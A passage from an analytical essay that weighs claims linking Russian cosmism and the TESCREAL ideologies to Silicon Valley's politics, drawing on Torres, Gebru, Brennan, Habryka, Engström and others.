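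It's also unclear whether Vaino wrote the article. Russian officials often collect academic degrees as a mark of status, and candidates need journal publications to get one. Vaino received an economics degree the year after the article appeared. Mikhail Gelfand, a biologist who helped found a group that exposes academic fraud, told The Moscow Times that Vaino might have signed other people's work. If so, the article would be poor evidence that Vernadsky had "deeply influenced" him.

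The noosphere has appeared in official documents too. Victoria Myznikova (2023), writing for the Environment & Society Portal, traces it to Boris Yeltsin's 1996 decree on sustainable development. Putin was therefore repeating inherited language when he linked the noosphere to sustainable development at an Asia-Pacific summit in 2000. The term then largely disappeared from policy documents until 2022, when it appeared in a draft strategy on "nature-like" technologies. The gas company Gazprom set up an ecological foundation in Vernadsky's name, and Russian businesses invoked him to defend their environmental reporting as a native tradition. Myznikova concludes that "noosphere" has become a "floating signifier", a word that different groups use to mean whatever suits them. This evidence falls far short of supporting Troy's claim that Putin wants the noosphere to replace the system of sovereign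 states.

### The nationalists who reject Musk

The Russians who have worked hardest to turn cosmism into a state ideology regard Silicon Valley as the enemy. The Izborsky Club, a nationalist think tank founded in 2012, has about fifty members and receives some of its funding from Putin's presidential administration. Juliette Faure reported in The Conversation in 2021 that the club had devoted the November 2020 issue of its journal to the opposition between cosmism and transhumanism. The club says that transhumanists, among whom it counts Musk, want to free the individual from human nature by merging people with machines. It says that cosmists take the biblical promise of resurrection literally and want to make humanity more spiritual, and that their work is part of Russia's historical mission.

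It uses "transhumanism" very loosely, applying the word to feminism, globalisation and even sustainable development, a policy that Putin had based on the noosphere twenty years earlier. Russian nationalists evidently disagree about what cosmism implies.

The club has ties to the military and to Konstantin Malofeev, a monarchist businessman, and a Russian strategic bomber was named "Izborsk" in 2014, so it isn't a fringe group. Outside the club, Valery Zorkin, the president of the Constitutional Court, quoted an advocate of cosmism in a 2019 speech and spoke of "universal salvation". Faure therefore gives Troy good reason to take cosmism seriously as a Russian political idea. But she weakens his conclusion, because the club's members value cosmism as an alternative to what they think Silicon Valley believes.

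Troy could reply that rivals often share intellectual roots, and that ideologues who denounce Musk in a journal might still find him useful. Both points are fair, but shared roots give no reason to expect cooperation, and the claim that the ideologues find Musk useful would require evidence that they cooperate with him.

### The Forum of the Future

The best candidate for evidence of a link is the Forum of the Future 2050, held in Moscow on 9 and 10 June 2025. The Tsargrad Institute, which Malofeev founded and Dugin directs, organised it. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, took part, as did the American broadcaster Alex Jones and Musk's father, Errol. Maria Engström, in *The Dark Enlightenment and the Return of Political Theology*, calls the event the first official forum of the Russian and American "Dark Enlightenment", a movement that combines enthusiasm for technology with a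 wish for authoritarian rule. The institute's report for the forum proposed autocracy, a sacred head of state, missions to Mars and the replacement of migrant workers with robots. It also cited an essay by the investor Peter Thiel on technological stagnation.

Engström finds political common ground between the two sides in their hostility to liberalism and their use of the Katechon, a biblical term for the force that holds back the Antichrist. Dugin and Thiel both took the Katechon from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist. Engström does not include cosmism in this common ground.

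Thiel does have one Russian source, Solovyov's story about the Antichrist, which he cited in an October 2024 interview. Solovyov counts as a cosmist under the broad definition, so this may be the clearest case of a Silicon Valley investor using a writer from that group. But Thiel took the story as a warning against a world government that promises peace and safety, which is almost the opposite of Fyodorov's wish for all humanity to unite in a single task.

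The contacts also look rather one-sided. Engström's list of prominent guests doesn't include Thiel or Elon Musk. Dugin has said that Thiel's representatives met him before the pandemic and that Thiel had read his book on geopolitics, but Engström cites only Dugin for this, and he has an obvious interest in appearing sought after. Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded, has helped Ukraine since the first days of the war. The forum is good evidence that some powerful Russians see the American tech right as a possible ally, but present convenience explains that just as well without Fyodorov's influence.

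Stronger evidence that Fyodorov's ideas reached California wouldn't change this, because people who drew on cosmism have held very different politics. In the 1920s many cosmists supported Trotsky, and Stalin's government persecuted them for it. Terbish recounts that in the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev and his ministers used cosmist language to argue for ending the Cold War. Gorbachev called for an "integrated universal consciousness", and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that the biosphere "recognizes no division into blocs". Thirty years later, the Izborsky Club was using cosmism to argue that Russia should stand apart from the West.

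## Do the seven TESCREAL ideologies belong together?

Troy calls the whole TESCREAL bundle illiberal, so his argument requires that what is true of cosmism also apply to effective altruists, rationalists and the rest. Whether it does depends on what connects the seven ideologies. Troy says he noticed the overlaps independently, but Gebru and Torres have argued for them at much greater length.

### The case for one bundle

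Torres's defence of the term, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, traces the ideologies back to the Extropians. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil took part in that movement, and one of its members coined the word "singularitarian". Yudkowsky later founded the rationalist community, effective altruism grew out of it, and longtermism developed among members of both. Torres connects cosmism to the others through Goertzel, whom Yudkowsky hired to work at his Singularity Institute.

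The same people also helped start the AI companies. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "AGI" to him, later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference that Torres credits with helping DeepMind get its first money from Thiel. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI", and that many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism.

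Torres's last argument is that these people want the same future. The essay describes an imaginary Silicon Valley party whose seventeen guests stand for real people, including Altman, Musk and Bostrom. The guests disagree about whether humans should survive alongside superintelligent machines, merge with them or make way for them. But they all want such machines built eventually and hope that conscious posthumans will spread through the universe.

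The family tree is good evidence about where the AI companies came from. It is weaker evidence about the origins of effective altruism, which *Against TESCREALISM* traces to MacAskill, Toby Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer. Torres answers that Ord co-wrote a defence of transhumanism with Bostrom and took a post at Bostrom's institute before effective altruism existed. Singer is harder to fit in, because he published his argument that people in rich countries must give to the distant poor in 1972, well before there were any Extropians.

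### What Bostrom's career shows

Bostrom is Torres's standard example because he has a connection to nearly every letter. His institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. But one person can hold ideas that have little to do with each other. Isaac Newton wrote about gravity, alchemy and biblical prophecy, and that doesn't make them one school of thought. Torres also chose Bostrom for his many connections, so his case doesn't show how typical they are. His connection to cosmism is the weakest. At the Truthdig event Torres could connect him to it only as a colleague of Goertzel's, and the version of the list in the later essay leaves cosmism out.

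Bostrom's work is better evidence of a connection than his career. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023), an interview with the writer R.U. Sirius, Torres explains that Bostrom first defined "existential risk" in 2002 as anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. Torres said at the Truthdig event that Bostrom widened the definition a year later to include utilitarian considerations. A central concept of longtermism therefore began as a transhumanist one. This connects the ideas of the two movements, although someone can worry about extinction today without caring whether posthumans ever exist.

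Transhumanism also existed for years without longtermism. Sirius edited the transhumanist magazine h+ in the late 2000s and mostly heard about life extension and other enhancements. He doesn't remember much talk of sacrificing people now for the sake of trillions of people later. Torres thought that sounded right, and said that during the 2000s people in these circles came to appreciate how big the future could be.

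A better test would look at ordinary members. Torres argues that a transhumanist probably believes in the Singularity, that a believer in the Singularity probably accepts a cosmist or longtermist picture of the future, and that someone who accepts that picture probably wants superintelligence to bring it about. If each "probably" means 80 per cent, only about half of transhumanists (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51) would hold all three views. Torres also writes that "nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist", while a commenter under the essay guessed that fewer than a fifth of tech company employees are, but neither cites a survey.

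### Who counts as a member

Ozy Brennan concedes quite a lot to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if it is delayed, both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. The peasant would need a term such as "liberal democracy" for what the two parties share, just as an outsider to Silicon Valley needs a term for what Yudkowsky and Andreessen share.

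Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres replies that the ideologies are distinct and that some effective altruists don't count as TESCREALists. To count, a person has to hold a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. Torres attributes most of the remaining disagreements to "the narcissism of small differences", and compares the seven ideologies to positions on a large wall map that are separate up close but seem to occupy the same spot from across the room.

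This keeps the bundle together by narrowing it, so a person who gives a tenth of their income to buy malaria nets and never thinks about mind uploading is now outside it, however devoted they are to effective altruism. The narrower bundle is close to plain transhumanism, and another commenter asked why Torres didn't just use that word. Torres's best answer is that the seven names record a history that "transhumanism" alone would hide. That's a fair reason to keep the acronym, but groups with a shared history can hold quite different beliefs today.

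Gebru and Torres, who coined the acronym, don't seem to agree on what the seven ideologies have in common. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the second half of the acronym, from rationalism to longtermism, doesn't have to be transhumanist. She thought all seven shared utilitarian maximising, the drive to produce as much value as possible. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. In the later essay, Torres allows that Gebru may not share the requirement of a posthuman eschatology.

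### Thought experiments and conduct

Brennan also accuses Torres of treating thought experiments as plans. One of Bostrom's, which Sirius quotes from Torres's writing, supposes a 1 per cent chance that the future will hold 10^52 digital lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, then has an expected value of

0.01 × 10^52 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

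That is vastly more people than have ever lived. Anyone who acted on the sum might accept almost any sacrifice in the present.

Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every kind use repugnant cases to find where a principle fails. Philosophers in these movements often treat calculations like Bostrom's as paradoxes and try to resolve them. Effective altruists also talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, has consistently advised people against taking harmful jobs.

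Brennan admits that this defence has a gap. Most ethicists ignore their own conclusions in their daily lives, but rationalists and effective altruists act on some of theirs, and nobody has a principled rule for when to stop following an argument. Torres is therefore right to ask where the reasoning might lead, but the evidence that it has led to anything terrible is weak. Brennan's list of the actions Torres objects to includes fundraising, taking part in government and advising people on how to talk to journalists, which political movements of every kind do.

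### The missing cosmists

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, singled out cosmism, the part of TESCREAL on which Troy's argument depends. On a December 2024 podcast, *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka (TBC episode)*, he said that he had never met a cosmist in about ten years of working in the field, and joked that he was apparently "in cahoots" with them.

Habryka accepted that the acronym refers to "a meaningful thing," which he calls the extended rationalist, effective altruist, AI safety and existential risk ecosystem. He therefore needs a long list to name the group, as Gebru and Torres did in their draft. He objects to their acronym because he thinks they designed it as an attack. Torres partly agrees, writing that it "isn't entirely inaccurate" to call TESCREAL a term of abuse, since they coined it for people they consider dangerous and often racist or sexist.

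On cosmism, Torres could answer that hardly anyone calls themselves an Extropian now either, though Extropian ideas are widespread in Silicon Valley. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?* describes Goertzel's cosmism as nearly identical to longtermism, except that longtermists are more explicit about the ethical basis for their plans for space. On that view, Habryka has met plenty of people with cosmist beliefs. But if cosmism is so close to longtermism, it adds little to the bundle. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism.

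Torres insists that nobody can tell the story of the race to superintelligence without all seven ideologies. In the case of cosmism, Goertzel himself seems more important to that story than his philosophy. He was already promoting the term "AGI" in 2007, three years before *A Cosmist Manifesto* came out. Gebru and Torres could drop the C and keep nearly all of their argument, but Troy would lose the connection between the acronym and Russia.

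### Other strands in the history of AI

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He blamed the shortage of serious academic engagement on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres answered that what counts as polemical is subjective, that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this dangerous, and that the term TESCREAL is new and spreading.

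The term TESCREAL is spreading. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* uses it critically, as its inventors do, to explain the quarrel over AI risk. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the seven more neutrally as "distinct but overlapping communities". Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory in 2023. The term's spread doesn't rebut Lazar, because a term can catch on without being accurate.

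In a stronger reply, Torres's essay challenges Lazar to explain the race to superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies. Even if Lazar couldn't, that would show only that the seven are necessary to the explanation, and his complaint is that they aren't enough. Torres and Gebru have themselves supplied some of what is missing. Torres told Sirius that the race also has an obvious financial cause, the billions that Microsoft and Google expect to earn, and that ideology doesn't drive AI research in general. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, had not belonged to the bundle. In her account, deep learning researchers joined forces with the TESCREAL people later, through companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. The bundle helps explain why some people wanted AGI when most of the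 field was laughing at them, but it explains much less about how their project became feasible.

### One utopia, opposite policies

The bundle includes people who want AGI as fast as possible and people who want governments to forbid it. The first group call themselves accelerationists and call the second "doomers". The two sides dislike each other intensely. Religion News Service reported that after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen blamed the "apocalypse cult" of AI doom, while Yudkowsky partly blamed the accelerationists.

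Torres regards this as a family dispute. Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, a leading figure in effective accelerationism, both hope that posthumans will settle the galaxy, but they disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* similarly says that many longtermists are cautious because they want to be very sure AGI will lead to utopia before anyone builds it.

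A little algebra shows how people with the same goal can favour opposite policies. Let V be the value of the utopia, p the chance that building AGI now would destroy it, q the smaller chance if people first learn to build AGI safely, and c the cost of waiting. Building now is better only if

(p − q)V < c.

Someone who thinks doom is very unlikely sees mainly the downside of delay. Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent, according to Arc, and his co-author Nate Soares puts them above 95 per cent, so to them almost any delay is justified. But they also think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, so Torres is right that they want to postpone the project rather than reject it.

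Some people have also been on both sides. Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. *Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of an apocalypse has encouraged members of the bundle to try to build AGI first.

Still, the two camps disagree about what should happen to humanity as well as about the odds. By Torres's account, Verdon doesn't mind if AI replaces humanity, provided it is conscious and spreads beyond the Earth, while Yudkowsky wants it to keep human values and let people survive as posthumans. Torres calls this the only "significant difference" between them, but it matters a great deal to anyone alive today. Torres argues that Yudkowsky is "pro-extinctionist" too, and quotes him saying he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about one another.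 His answer concerned a forced choice, so it is poor evidence of what he wants.

Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Part of this dispute is about personal identity. If an uploaded copy of your mind isn't you, a world of uploads may have no survivors, even among the people who chose to join it.

Andreessen fits the group poorly for another reason. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. This is in tension with Brennan's 2024 essay, which describes both Andreessen and Yudkowsky as expecting the future to get very strange. Andreessen seemed happy to be included, at least for a while. In 2023 his Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList".

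### Authoritarianism and the tech right

Troy's charge concerns how to govern now, and people who share a vision of the distant future can still disagree about that. On AI, Yudkowsky wants states to impose a ban through law and treaties, while Verdon wants them to leave developers alone. You therefore can't infer from the TESCREAL label whether someone wants more regulation or less. Neither position is authoritarian in itself, since democracies prohibit some technologies and deregulate others.

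Torres shares Troy's worry about ends and means. At the Truthdig event, Torres described leaving longtermism partly because of reading about utopian movements that became violent. If the end is paradise and the ends justify the means, Torres asked, "what means are off the table?" This concern deserves some weight because Torres is a former insider. But the attack on Altman's home is a poor example of the danger. The man charged had cited Yudkowsky's influence, but his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and Religion News Service reports that AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack.

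Torres's remarks about the tech right support Troy less than they first seem to. Torres told Sirius that TESCREALism is what the far-right commentator Richard Hanania calls the "tech right", but also said in that interview that the concept was supposed to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements. If Torres designed the term to pick out the worst of transhumanism, finding right-wing extremists among the people it covers can't show that transhumanism produces them. Torres granted that left-wing transhumanists exist, naming Hughes, a democratic socialist, but thought them much less influential than Bostrom.

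Sirius remembers that around 2007 many people in the official transhumanist organisation considered themselves mainstream liberals. He suspects that the movement's public image changed when Thiel and Musk attached themselves to its ideas and drew in people who shared their politics. This is only one person's recollection, but if he's right, rich men with right-wing politics influenced transhumanism more than it influenced them. Troy uses the ideologies to explain Silicon Valley's turn to the right, so he would have cause and effect largely backwards.

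Brennan, Habryka and Lazar were all arguing with Gebru and Torres. *Against TESCREALISM* attacks Troy's column directly, and much of it concerns politics. The blogger says 72 per cent of effective altruists are on the left or centre-left. This weakens Troy's argument less than the blogger thinks, because Troy concedes that tech workers' donations have favoured Democrats and is writing about prominent figures such as Musk. The blogger also says he knows no transhumanist, effective altruist or rationalist who supports Putin, and that the posts about Putin he has seen on the Effective Altruism Forum are about how the invasion of Ukraine made the end of the world more likely.

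His better argument is about guilt by association. One could group democracy with fascism and communism as "Demotism" because all three claim to rule for the people, and then blame democracy for deaths caused by the other two. Troy does something similar when he holds the politics of Russian cosmism against people who buy malaria nets. Even if the bundle is real, Torres says its members share a hope for a posthuman future, and that hope doesn't involve Russian nationalism. But the blogger admits he is no expert on cosmism, allows that "maybe it's illiberal and pro-Putin", and doesn't notice that the C in TESCREAL stands for Goertzel's programme.
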